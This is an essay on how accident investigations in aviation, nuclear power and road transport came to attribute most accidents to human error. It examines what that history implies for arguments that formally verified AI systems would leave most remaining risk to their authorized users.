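# Human error in accident records after automation matured, and what it implies for authorized users of AI systems

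## The argument and the terms it uses

As aircraft, reactors and other hazardous machines became more reliable during the twentieth century, accident reports more often named people and organizations among the causes. Aviation has the best-known version of this history. The *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, divides it into eras. In the technical era, from the early 1900s to the late 1960s, safety work concentrated on the aircraft. By the early 1970s better technology and regulation had made accidents much rarer, and safety work expanded to include human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act around equipment and each other. In the mid-1990s it expanded again to include the culture and policies of the organizations that employ those people.

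Turbine engines, which were far more reliable than the big piston engines they replaced, account for part of the change. David Learmount of FlightGlobal writes that as technical causes grew less common, the human role became the focus for anyone trying to improve safety. *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, from ARPANSA, Australia's radiation and nuclear safety regulator, describes the same sequence in safety management in general, which it divides into technological, human, organisational and "holistic" ages.

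In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) described an "ironic reversal" in aviation accidents. In the early years, more often than not, "the aircraft killed the pilot". By 2000, some people saw the crew as deadlier than the aircraft, and published estimates attributed 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents at least partly to human error. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, described the trend behind that figure. Over some 40 years, accidents due to mechanical failure alone had fallen markedly, while those due at least in part to human error had fallen much more slowly.

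An argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this history. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software does what its specifications require, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests that AI coding agents could make such proofs practical at scale. If that happens and AI follows the pattern of aviation, much of the remaining danger would come from authorized users, and more proofs about the software would not reduce that danger. Whether this conclusion follows depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

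### The terms

In accident records, *human error* is a person's action or omission that a report lists as a cause of an accident because it fell short of what the person intended or the job required. An everyday example comes from James Reason, the Manchester psychologist whose ideas shaped much of this field. One afternoon in the early 1970s, he spooned cat food into an open teapot while a hungry cat howled at the kitchen door. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) retell the story in *Good and bad reasons*, their history of Reason's models, and quote the definition he later settled on, that an error is a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance.

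That is a psychologist's definition, and accident records need a different one. Putting cat food in the teapot is an error whether or not anyone reports it, but a human error is in the records only because an investigator wrote it down. Reason also distinguished errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Shappell and Wiegmann give the example of a driver who always goes five to ten miles an hour over the limit. The words "or the job required" cover violations, since investigators name those as causes too.

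An *active error* happens during the event and takes effect at once, as when a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake. A *latent error* happens earlier, in design, maintenance, procedures or management, but its effect appears only during the event, as when a landlord takes the battery out of a smoke alarm months before a kitchen fire. The distinction comes from Reason (1990), *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, which uses the word "failures" instead of "errors". Active failures come mostly from people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers, ships' crews and control-room staff, while latent failures come mostly from designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff, who are far from the event in time and place.

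An *organizational factor* is a condition, set by management, regulation, staffing or procedure, that makes errors or equipment failures more likely. A restaurant owner who schedules only one cook for Saturday night creates one, but may have had a good case for doing so. This is why Reason replaced the term "latent errors" with "latent conditions". According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall advised the change because he saw that a decision can weaken a system without being a mistake. "Latent conditions" therefore covers both latent errors and organizational factors. The narrower terms are still worth keeping, because only a latent error involves somebody's lapse.

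An *operator* is a trained person who runs an aircraft, reactor or plant, such as an airline captain. Technology companies sometimes use the same word for a business that puts an AI system into use and sets its permissions, but *deployer* is a clearer name. A dental practice that lets a scheduling assistant read the calendar, but not the patient files, is a deployer. An *authorized user* is a person with legitimate access and the right to command the system, such as the practice's receptionist, who logs in and tells the assistant to move Tuesday's appointments. Someone who has stolen the receptionist's password is an intruder and falls outside the argument, even if the damage is similar. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. If the assistant is an agent, a mistaken instruction can become a mistaken act with no person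 in between.

A *component proof* is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that one part of a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. For example, one could prove that a calculator's addition routine returns the right sum for every pair of numbers up to a fixed size, but a shopper who types 90 instead of 9 would still get the wrong bill. Engineers call producing such proofs formal verification, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says it offers a 100 percent guarantee, "given specified assumptions". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A teacher who wants to take a class swimming in a lake makes a small one from the lifeguard's certificate, the depth of the water and the number of adults. A component proof can be one piece of evidence in a safety case,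 alongside others such as test results and training records.

The *residual* is the risk that remains after a given class of failures has gone. If every car had brakes that could not fail, crashes from ice, speed and sleepy drivers would be the residual. Analysts measure it as a share or a rate. A *share* is the fraction of accidents attributed in reports to a given kind of cause. A *rate* is the number of accidents of a given kind per unit of activity, such as a million flights. With the perfect brakes, sleepy drivers would cause a larger share of crashes even if they crashed at the same rate.

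### Failures that line up

Investigators and analysts have sorted many accident records using categories that derive from Reason's account of how accidents happen. A hazardous technology has many layers of defence: engineered ones such as alarms, barriers and automatic shutdowns, then trained people, then procedures and administrative controls. Every layer has weaknesses, but a weakness in one layer usually does no harm because the next layer stops the hazard. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard reach a victim. Some holes come from active failures and are usually short-lived, while others come from latent conditions and may last for years.

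In the 1980s Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" that wait in the body until some outside stress turns them into disease. Larouzee and Le Coze date the first drawing to 1987, when Wreathall sketched overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee proposed the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. Throughout, the claim remained that each cause is, in the words of the 1990 paper, "necessary but singly insufficient".

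One of Reason's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Several active failures combined to leave the doors open. But the crew was also overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth had left the ship's bow low in the water. The official inquiry concluded that the people at the controls had inherited defects created by poor design, conflicting goals, defective organization and bad management decisions.

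Reason thought this was typical, and cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants from 1983 and 1984. By Reason's estimate, at least 92 percent were man-made, but only about 8 percent began with the operators. Most started in maintenance work or in decisions made higher up.

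Shappell and Wiegmann admired the theory but complained that it never defined the holes. Working from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, they built a coding scheme that does, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels, and the analyst works backwards through them from the crash:

- Unsafe acts: a pilot flies into cloud with permission to fly only in clear weather.
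- Preconditions for unsafe acts: the crew are tired and communicate badly.
- Unsafe supervision: somebody paired two inexperienced pilots for a night flight into bad weather.
- Organizational influences: a budget cut has reduced training and flying hours.

By 2001 analysts had applied the scheme to more than 1,000 military accidents, and Wiegmann and Shappell were extending it to American commercial crashes from 1990 to 1996. ICAO's manual teaches the Swiss cheese model to national regulators and airlines. So a row for "unsafe supervision" in a table of accidents is a category that analysts had before they read the reports.

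### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the inference from machines to AI runs as follows.

1. Findings of human error identify something real in accidents and do not merely reflect how investigators write reports.
2. Where equipment became reliable, human and organizational failures make up most of what remains.
3. A component proof cannot reduce such failures.
4. Authorized users stand to AI systems roughly as operators stood to machines.

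Conclusion: once engineers have proved the AI components correct, authorized users will leave a comparable residual.

The findings identify something real only if the pilot did what the report describes, the act made the accident more likely, and an investigator who used a different method, or who did not know how the flight ended, would also judge that it fell short. The last two conditions cannot be taken for granted. Under ICAO's definition, people view active failures as unsafe acts "with the benefit of hindsight". *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape how the analysis is done and, through that, its results. All four levels of HFACS describe people and their organizations, so the scheme can sort human causes but cannot show how much they matter beside mechanical ones.

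The claim about what remains concerns shares of accidents, so it needs counts from before and after the equipment improved, in an industry where it demonstrably did improve, with the same rule for attributing mechanical and human causes. The trend in Wiegmann and Shappell's report does not quite meet that standard, because it compares accidents due to mechanical failure *alone* with accidents due *at least in part* to human error, so a crash with both causes counts as human error. The share also depends on whose errors are counted. In Reason's nuclear figures, human error is easily the majority if designers, managers and maintenance staff are included, but falls far short of it if only operators are.

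Whether the premise about component proofs is true depends on what "reduce" means. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify the behaviour of AI agents, treats a safety certificate as a partial guarantee that depends on how complete the specification is, and *AI Security Priorities* accepts that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks. Both statements could be true even if proofs prevented a good deal of harm from human error. In Reason's model an accident has to get through every layer of defence, so one reliable layer would stop some mistakes from hurting anyone. The premise is true only if no proved component can be such a layer, perhaps because software cannot tell a mistaken command from a sound one. For example, the designers of an agent that pays invoices can prove that it never pays more than $10,000 at a time, but they would find it much harder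 to specify, let alone prove, that the clerk has picked the right supplier.

The comparison between users and operators requires only that the two groups share whatever produced the operators' errors. Reason's 1990 account includes some candidates: layers of automatic defence had made systems opaque to the people in charge of them, and those people had moved further from the process and spent most of their time monitoring it. The industrial residual, however, came from people and organizations together, while the conclusion mentions only users. The managers and designers behind most of Reason's root causes correspond to deployers and developers, not to a user such as the receptionist. For the conclusion to hold, either users' own errors must be enough to produce a comparable residual, or the argument must include the deployer as well.

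The word "comparable" is also ambiguous. If it means comparable in kind, the argument yields the weak conclusion that authorized users will leave some risk that the proofs do not cover. One realistic case is enough to establish this. If the clerk names the wrong supplier and the agent pays exactly as instructed, the money is lost even though every proved property holds. The weak conclusion therefore does not depend on eighty years of crash reports, and it would hold even if the first two premises were false.

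If "comparable" is a claim about size, the argument leads to the strong conclusion that authorized users will dominate the remaining risk. This conclusion does depend on the accident records, but it also requires two other things to be true. Proofs would have to cover most of the ways AI components fail, since the unproved failures might otherwise easily cause more harm than users' mistakes. Users would also have to cause more harm than intruders, deployers and gaps in the specifications, and the four premises do not compare users with any of these.

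## How an accident report comes to name human error

Whether the first premise is true depends partly on how investigators reach a finding of human error. An investigator starts with the damage and works backwards, asking what caused each event. The chain of causes has no natural end, so the investigator has to choose where to stop, and that choice can decide whether the accident counts as human error.

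### Where the search stops

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Airlines TriStar was circling near Miami at 2,000 feet while its crew dealt with a blown bulb on the landing-gear display. Harris recounts in *Improving aircraft safety* (2014) that they were all absorbed in the problem and, although an alarm sounded, none of them noticed that the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft descended gently until it crashed in the Everglades.

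An investigator who traces this crash to the bulb has found an equipment failure. Another might ask why an autopilot could disengage without the crew noticing, which could point to design. A third might ask why nobody was assigned to watch the instruments, which could point to training and procedures. The official report gave the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1999) observed that analysts of industrial accidents typically find the "root cause" in an error by someone directly involved in the flow of events, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. He thought that investigators follow a stop rule, usually without stating it. They trace each chain of causes back until they reach something abnormal enough to explain what followed but familiar enough to need no explanation itself. A person's last action fits well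 because it is close to the damage, everyone knows that people make mistakes, and it is easy to imagine the person doing something else. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche thought that people accept the first familiar explanation because the unknown frightens them, and *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong* applies this idea to accident investigation.

An unstated rule can also change without anyone noticing. Rasmussen worried that investigators tend to see what their profession is discussing at the time, which was technical faults in one period and human errors in the next. If he was right, some changes in the recorded causes of accidents reflect changes in what investigators noticed rather than in how accidents happened.

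Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. It makes the last action before an accident look worse. To someone reading about the Everglades crash, the altimeter is obviously the instrument that mattered, but the crew didn't know how the flight would end. Dekker argues in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that people who know the outcome build a tidy story leading up to it and make those involved look bad enough to match.

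His main example is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after leaving Miami in 1996 when oxygen generators in the cargo hold caught fire, killing all 110 people on board. Employees of a maintenance contractor had shipped the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged some of them. But the work card told mechanics to cap any generator that had not been "expended", meaning fired. The generators they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, but most could still fire. Many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from instructions in English. They also had no shipping caps in Miami.

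The mechanics did leave the caps off, and caps would have made a fire less likely, so the finding of human error is not false. But looking further back changes how far the mechanics seem to have fallen short and what anyone should do about it.

### The wrong lever

A case from the Second World War shows that investigators can stop too early. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory and studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusually high number of crash landings. According to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, he found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, sat side by side and were used one after the other. Busy pilots therefore sometimes retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear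 control and a wedge to the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

In 1947, Paul Fitts and Jones put "pilot errors" in quotation marks and looked for patterns in them. Practically all pilots, however skilled or experienced, said they sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. The throttle, mixture and propeller controls, for instance, were arranged differently in different types of aircraft. Pilots misread instruments or worked the wrong control fairly often, especially when busy, and Fitts and Jones could link these mistakes to particular features of the displays and controls.

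Earlier investigators had reasons for blaming the pilot. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, they could show that the pilot had the information needed to act correctly. The pilot was also the human closest to the accident who could have acted differently, so it seemed obvious that the pilot was the cause. But by the same reasoning, the pilot would be the cause even if almost nobody could use the cockpit reliably.

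Read and colleagues write that these errors virtually disappeared after the redesign. This is stronger evidence than rereading accident reports could provide, because someone changed the suspected cause and observed the result. It doesn't show that most human errors can be fixed as easily, since two identical switches are an unusually clear design fault.

### Two analysts and the same reports

If investigators habitually stop at the operator, their reports should often name operators as causes and rarely name managers. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at Glasgow, and Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, checked this in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*. They examined 27 reports that Canada's Transportation Safety Board published between 1996 and 2002, on events ranging from the loss of Swissair flight 111 to aircraft passing too close to each other.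 Each man separately extracted the causes and labelled them without a fixed list of categories. They then agreed on common terms so that they could compare results.

One analyst, J, attributed 56 percent of probable causes to human error (58 percent by the paper's counts), and the other, M, attributed 75 percent. Human error accounted for a much smaller share of contributing factors, 22 percent for J and 28 percent for M. Company management was about as common, at 28 and 27 percent. The table gives the counts and the percentages calculated from them.

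| | Analyst J | Analyst M |
|---|---|---|
| Human error among probable causes | 31 of 53 (58%) | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| Human error among contributing factors | 8 of 35 (23%) | 19 of 71 (27%) |
| Company management among contributing factors | 10 of 35 (29%) | 19 of 71 (27%) |
| Human error among causes and factors combined | 39 of 88 (44%) | 52 of 115 (45%) |
| Reports with human error as a probable cause | 18 of 27 (67%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

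The Canadian board lists causes and contributing factors together, so the two analysts had to separate them by their own judgment. Most of their disagreement came from this step, and they differed on how often to call human error the cause. When causes and factors are combined, human error makes up 44 percent of one analyst's list and 45 percent of the other's.

The same step also explains why managers account for only about 1 percent of the probable causes. Johnson and Holloway concluded that they themselves had been predisposed to see human error as a more salient cause than management or regulation. Both had more than ten years' experience with safety-critical systems and knew the literature on organizational causes, yet they still put the operator first when working at a desk long after the investigation had finished.

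In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) itself separates probable causes from contributing factors. Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, repeated the exercise on 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004, covering aviation, railways, roads, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials. This time organizations, meaning companies and regulators, accounted for about 50 percent of all causes and factors, compared with 31 or 32 percent for individuals, including maintenance workers as well as operators. Only 15 or 16 of the reports, depending on the analyst, named an individual without also naming an organization, while more than twice as many named an organization but no individual.

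In its major investigations, the NTSB does not stop as soon as it has someone to blame, though critics complain that investigators do. In the major aviation reports that Holloway and Johnson studied, more than half of those that named an individual also named an organization. The complaint may be closer to the truth for smaller investigations. Wiegmann and Shappell examined 119 crashes of U.S. airlines and commuter carriers from 1990 to 1996 in which the NTSB had named the crew as a cause. The NTSB had also cited a supervisory or organizational failure in only 16 percent of them.

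Wiegmann and Shappell saw two possible explanations for their low figure. Either organizations matter less in commercial crashes than Reason's theory suggests, or they contribute to most crashes but investigators rarely identify their role. The major reports support the second explanation, since the same agency found organizational causes much more often when it investigated at length. However, the two samples hardly overlap in time, and accidents that get a full investigation may differ from the rest.

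The kind of accident also affects how often reports name individuals as causes. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, Johnson and Holloway compare their early aviation results for Canada and the United States. Individuals accounted for 50 percent of causes and factors in Canada and 37 percent in the United States, while organizations accounted for 22 percent in Canada and 48 percent in the United States. They attribute the gap to the many private pilots and small aircraft in the Canadian reports. When one person does nearly everything on a flight, investigators have few organizational causes to find.

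### Where "70 to 80 percent" comes from

Wiegmann and Shappell cite three sources for the familiar claim that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents: a 1994 paper by David O'Hare and colleagues, a 1993 paper by Yacavone on naval mishaps, and a 1999 paper of their own. This figure is a share of accidents, not of causes. Rasmussen reports the same range for industrial accidents.

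The share attributed to human error depends heavily on whether one counts reports or causes. In the 21 major American road accidents that Holloway and Johnson coded, human error appeared in 67 or 71 percent of the reports but made up only 31 or 34 percent of the causes. The Canadian aviation reports show the same gap. The claims that human error is involved in most accidents and that most causes are not human error may therefore both be true of the same reports.

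As with Reason's nuclear figures, the share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on whose errors count. Young (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, complains that Reason's theory effectively makes human error a contributory factor in 100 percent of accidents, since somebody designed, bought or managed whatever went wrong. Read and colleagues find that commonly used figures range from 50 to 90 percent, depending on the industry.

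In a 1993 review, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel collected estimates of the share of accidents attributed to human error from surveys dating from 1960 to 1990. The estimates rose over that period from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. People's work with machines probably did not change enough in thirty years to explain a fourfold increase, and the surveys counted different things. They covered industries as different as nuclear power and weapons systems. Most concentrated on errors in operation, but some also included design, maintenance and management. We therefore cannot tell from these estimates how much of the rise reflects a change in accidents and how much reflects differences in who was counting and what they counted.

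Two other findings fit the curve badly. Ridgway notes in *Error prone?* that the British Royal Flying Corps attributed 90 percent of its pilots' deaths in the First World War to "their own deficiencies", when aircraft were far from reliable. In preliminary results from American accident reports, Johnson and Holloway found that the share of operator error fell between 1976–84 and 1996–2004 as the organizational share rose, but that the operator share increased again in reports from 2004 to 2006.

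Read and colleagues trace the famous claim that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which assigned 94 percent of crashes to drivers and about 2 percent each to vehicles and the environment. The underlying survey covered crashes from 2005 to 2007, and its investigators gave each crash a single "critical reason". The agency defined this as the immediate reason for the critical event before the crash, often the last failure in the causal chain, and warned against treating it as the cause of the crash.

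The survey's definition is a written stop rule. One of Holloway and Johnson's examples shows what it leaves out. In 2002 a motorcoach ran off an interstate in New York State after its driver, who had not rested enough while off duty, fell asleep. The NTSB also named a second driver who saw the fatigue and did nothing, poor oversight by the bus company and by its parent company, and the lack of restraints for passengers. If the 94 percent survey had included this crash, it would have recorded the sleeping driver as the critical reason and left the other four findings out of its total.

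When a study allows only one reason per crash, it assigns a large share of crashes to drivers mostly because drivers are usually the last people who could have prevented them. Other factors may still have played a large role.

### Cause or symptom

Researchers have argued for decades about what to conclude when a report names human error. Read and colleagues date the open dispute to a NATO conference in the early 1980s, where David Woods urged investigators to look "behind human error" at how design produces it. Hollnagel went further and questioned whether human error existed at all. Dekker later described the two sides as an old view, in which unreliable people threaten a basically safe system, and a new view, in which human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. In the new view, people do what makes sense to them given their tools, their goals and what they know, so an error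 should be the start of an investigation.

Dekker particularly objects to sorting errors into types, including with HFACS, the scheme that Shappell and Wiegmann built. He argues that labels such as "poor decision" or "loss of situation awareness" only repeat "human error" in more fashionable words. Saying that a pilot lost situation awareness just means that the pilot missed something that turned out to matter, which everyone already knew. Extending the analysis to supervisors, as HFACS does, can just produce a more senior person to blame. He calls counting errors "entirely arbitrary and ultimately meaningless".

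Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also objects to blaming operators, but she does not fully side with Dekker. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues that safety has to be built into the system as a whole. She attacks Hollnagel's later programme, which studies how people's adjustments usually make things go right, because she thinks it focuses almost entirely on operators. She also rejects the idea that engineers think of people as components that ought to behave like machines. In her experience, engineers often count on operators to notice and fix faults in the equipment.

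Shappell and Wiegmann argue for counting errors on practical grounds. When a part breaks, investigators have wreckage, metallurgical tests and a well-organized database, so the industry can see which failures recur and fix them. But engineers and front-line operators with little background in human factors built most databases of human error, and the vague terms in them made patterns hard to see. Using HFACS, they found that about 60 percent of their 119 crashes involved a skill-based error, a slip in some practised action, while about 29 percent involved a poor decision. Separating the two is useful because they call for different remedies. Shappell and Wiegmann do not regard pilot error as a full explanation. Dekker himself quotes them calling that approach "overly simplistic, if not naive".

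They also checked whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. An aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot independently coded 319 causal factors, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders' kappa was 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual conventions this is good agreement, which is hard to reconcile with Dekker's claim that classification is entirely arbitrary.

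But the coders only classified causes that the NTSB had already identified. Their agreement shows that two people can give a finding the same label, but not that two investigators would reach the same finding about the same accident. It also could not reveal hindsight bias, since both coders knew that every flight had ended in an accident.

Some evidence gathered with HFACS supports its critics. *Routes to failure* used the scheme to study 41 accidents to aircraft registered in Taiwan and found statistically significant links between operators' errors and inadequacies in their organizations. Such links are roughly what one would expect if errors were symptoms. But they could also partly reflect thoroughness, because an investigator who looks hard for one kind of failure may look hard for the other.

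A modest form of the first premise holds despite this dispute. Pilots pulled the wrong lever and mechanics left off the caps, and these acts helped cause accidents. It is much less certain that a second investigator, or one who did not know the outcome, would have judged the acts substandard, and coding studies cannot settle this. The percentages are even less reliable, because changing the counting rule can move them by 20 points or more for the same accidents.

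### When the blame moves to design

A defender of the argument about AI can accept nearly all of this and reply that it makes no difference. Even if Dekker is right that most operator errors are symptoms of bad schedules, muddled instructions and hurried managers, a component proof does not cover those organizational causes either.

The reply holds for ValuJet, because no proof about the aircraft's software would have supplied the shipping caps missing from a hangar in Miami. It also holds for the bus company that failed to supervise its drivers, and for most of what Holloway and Johnson counted as organizational.

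It does not work for the B-17. Today an engineer could specify that the landing gear must not retract while the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, and could prove that the control software obeys this rule, assuming the weight sensor works. A pilot on the runway might still pull the wrong lever, but the wheels would stay down. The pilot would have made the error, but the design would be to blame for it, and the proved software would prevent the harm.

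The proof would not be enough by itself. Someone first had to learn, by studying pilots and crashes, that pilots confuse the two controls. The rule would also not protect a pilot who raised the gear a few seconds before touchdown, unless the specification covered that case too. Chapanis's rubber wheel prevents the confusion itself, but the evidence that it works has to come from pilots using it. Still, a better specification might have prevented an accident that a report attributes to "human error". The same applies to "user error", the label that Amazon gave an incident involving one of its AI tools.

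It is hard to tell from the counts how many accidents are like the B-17's. Design accounted for only 4 or 5 percent of probable causes and 9 or 15 percent of contributing factors in the Canadian reports. Design flaws appeared in 43 percent of the American road reports by one analyst's count and 62 percent by the other's. But some of those were flaws that no software specification would fix, such as missing passenger restraints and hard surfaces inside a school bus.

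The counts may also miss design faults. For a cluster of Canadian incidents from 1998, one analyst recorded flaws in the aircraft's design where the other recorded the management failures behind them. Such faults are even harder to find in HFACS, which puts equipment design under "resource management", at the organizational level. Wiegmann and Shappell found problems of any kind in that category in only three of their 119 crashes. They list operating a switch by mistake as a standard example of a skill-based error. The errors of Chapanis's bomber pilots would therefore have been counted in the 60 percent, and nothing in the table would have suggested examining the switches.

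## What a rising share of human error does and does not show

The share of accidents attributed to human error rises when equipment improves faster than people do, so a rising share does not necessarily mean that people are making more errors, even if investigators judge every cause correctly.

### Shares and rates

Suppose machines cause 80 accidents per million flights and people cause 20. Over some decades, engineers cut the machine-caused accidents to 4 per million, and better training cuts the human-caused ones to 10. The human share rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent (10 of 14), although people now cause half as many accidents per flight and flying is about seven times safer.

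In general, let *s* be the human share at the start, *h* the fraction of human-caused accidents that remains and *m* the fraction of machine-caused accidents that remains. Then:

new share = *hs* / (*hs* + *m*(1 − *s*))

In the example, *s* is 0.2, *h* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.05, so the new share is 0.10/0.14, or about 0.71. The share rises whenever *h* is larger than *m*. Only the ratio of *h* to *m* matters, so very different histories can produce the same share.

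| Accidents per million flights | Machine-caused | Human-caused | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Later, if people improve | 4 | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Later, if people stay the same | 8 | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| Later, if people get worse | 16 | 40 | 56 | 71% |

The strong conclusion about AI, that authorized users will account for most of the remaining risk, is a claim about their share of that risk. It could be true and not matter much if the total remaining risk is small enough.

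The accident rate can fall a long way even while people worry about the share of accidents attributed to human error. Wiegmann and Shappell, in *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, calculate that the US Navy and Marine Corps would have lost more than 800 aircraft in 2000 at the 1950 accident rate. But a low rate doesn't guarantee few accidents, because activity can grow. The same book includes a projection of up to 50 major airline accidents a year worldwide in the 2000s if traffic grew as expected and the rate stayed the same.

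### The ceiling on what proofs can remove

If component proofs could remove a fraction *f* of the total risk, 1 − *f* would remain, so risk would fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). At the start of the example, machines cause 80 percent of accidents, so perfect machines would make flying five times safer. After the improvements in the second row, machines cause 4 accidents in 14, so perfecting them would make flying only 1.4 times safer. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to show that speeding up one part of a program helps little once the other parts take up most of the time.

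The argument about AI is right that once components are very reliable, further proofs about them cannot reduce risk much. But the possible reduction depends on how much of the risk comes from components now, and an industry whose components still fail often has yet to achieve most of it. Aviation's present share of human error is therefore weak evidence of how much proofs could do for AI.

It is also a mistake to read *f* straight off a table of accident causes, because some accidents have more than one.

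### Accidents that need two failures

An engine fails, and the pilot shuts down the wrong one. Neither the failure nor the mistake would have caused a crash alone. Total risk therefore has three terms:

*R* = *M* + *H* + *J*

Here *M* is the rate of accidents that need only a machine failure, *H* is the rate of those that need only a human error, and *J* is the rate of joint accidents, which need both. An analyst who counts every accident with any human error as human will report a human rate of *H* + *J* and a mechanical rate of *M*.

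Suppose that, per million flights, 50 accidents have only mechanical causes (*M*), 20 have only human causes (*H*) and 30 have both (*J*). Perfect equipment would prevent 80 of these 100 accidents, a fivefold reduction, and perfect crews would prevent 50. These figures add up to more than 100 because either improvement would prevent the 30 joint accidents. The analyst's table would count the joint accidents as human and show an even split, so a reader might conclude that perfect equipment could at best halve the number of accidents.

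The joint term, *J*, is roughly the rate of equipment failures that need a response, multiplied by the chance that the crew mishandle one badly enough to crash. If engineers cut equipment failures by 90 percent and crews perform as well as before, *M* falls to 5 and *J* to 3, while *H* stays at 20. Accidents in the "human" column then fall from 50 to 23, but their share of all accidents rises from 50 to 82 percent.

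This is a problem for the third premise, that a component proof cannot reduce human failures. Proved software could have blocked the effect of a pilot's mistake with the B-17's landing gear. A proof can also prevent the mistake itself in a joint accident, where a crew mishandles a component fault. If engineers prove that an engine controller is free of some fault, no crew will mishandle that fault, and some accidents that investigators would have filed under human error will not happen.

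But crews may become less capable. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM + ICR)* (1998), a study by the American and European aerospace industry associations (AIA and AECMA), examined accidents in which crews responded wrongly to a problem with one engine that they should have been able to handle. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for the study after a turboprop crashed at Raleigh-Durham in 1994, killing 15 passengers and both crew. The pilot had wrongly concluded from a warning light that an engine had failed.

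Engines had become much more reliable over the previous 20 years, yet the rate per departure of accidents in which crews mishandled an engine failure had hardly changed. Crews must therefore have become more likely to mishandle a failure when one occurred. The study group thought one reason was that engines failed so rarely that many crews had little or no experience of a real failure. Training did not make up for this. Many simulators lacked the noise and vibration of a failing engine, and there were about two accidents a year during engine-failure practice in real aircraft, compared with about three a year in ordinary service.

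Some evidence points the other way. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a study by Roelen and Wever of 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000. Inappropriate responses to failures were more common in the oldest aircraft (25 percent) than in the newest (4 percent). Perhaps newer cockpits make failures easier to handle. However, Roelen and Wever compared pilots' actions with the manufacturer's manual, so they counted pilots as wrong if they followed different instructions from their airline.

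The engine problem also persisted. In a later review published by the FAA, a team of manufacturers examined the most severe engine-related events from 2001 to 2012. The team found that operational factors, including wrong responses to engine malfunctions, drove the risk in mature fleets, especially outside the scheduled airlines. Better components will reduce accidents that combine a malfunction with a wrong response, but only if people lose their skill more slowly than the malfunctions disappear.

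### Naval accidents, 1977 to 1992

In 2001, Wiegmann and Shappell described a 40-year trend in accident causes, citing their own earlier study of US naval aviation, which covers only 16 years. That study, *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 1996), examined all accidents in Classes A, B and C, with A the most serious. Mechanical and human error accidents both fell steadily, but human error accidents fell much more slowly.

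According to their book, purely mechanical accidents and accidents involving human error were about equally common in 1977. By 1992, the purely mechanical ones had been "virtually eliminated", while those involving human error had fallen by 50 percent. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2002) plots both as accidents per 100,000 flight hours, so the decline does not merely reflect less flying. These figures imply that the total accident rate fell by nearly three-quarters, while the share involving human error rose from about half to almost all.

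Other sources confirm that military flying became much safer. *Human Error Mishap Causation in Naval Aviation* (Alkov, 1987) reports that the Navy's losses fell over 33 years from almost 18 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours to 3.5. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety*, an audit for Congress, found that Class A accidents across all the US services fell from about 4.3 to 1.5 per 100,000 hours between 1975 and 1995.

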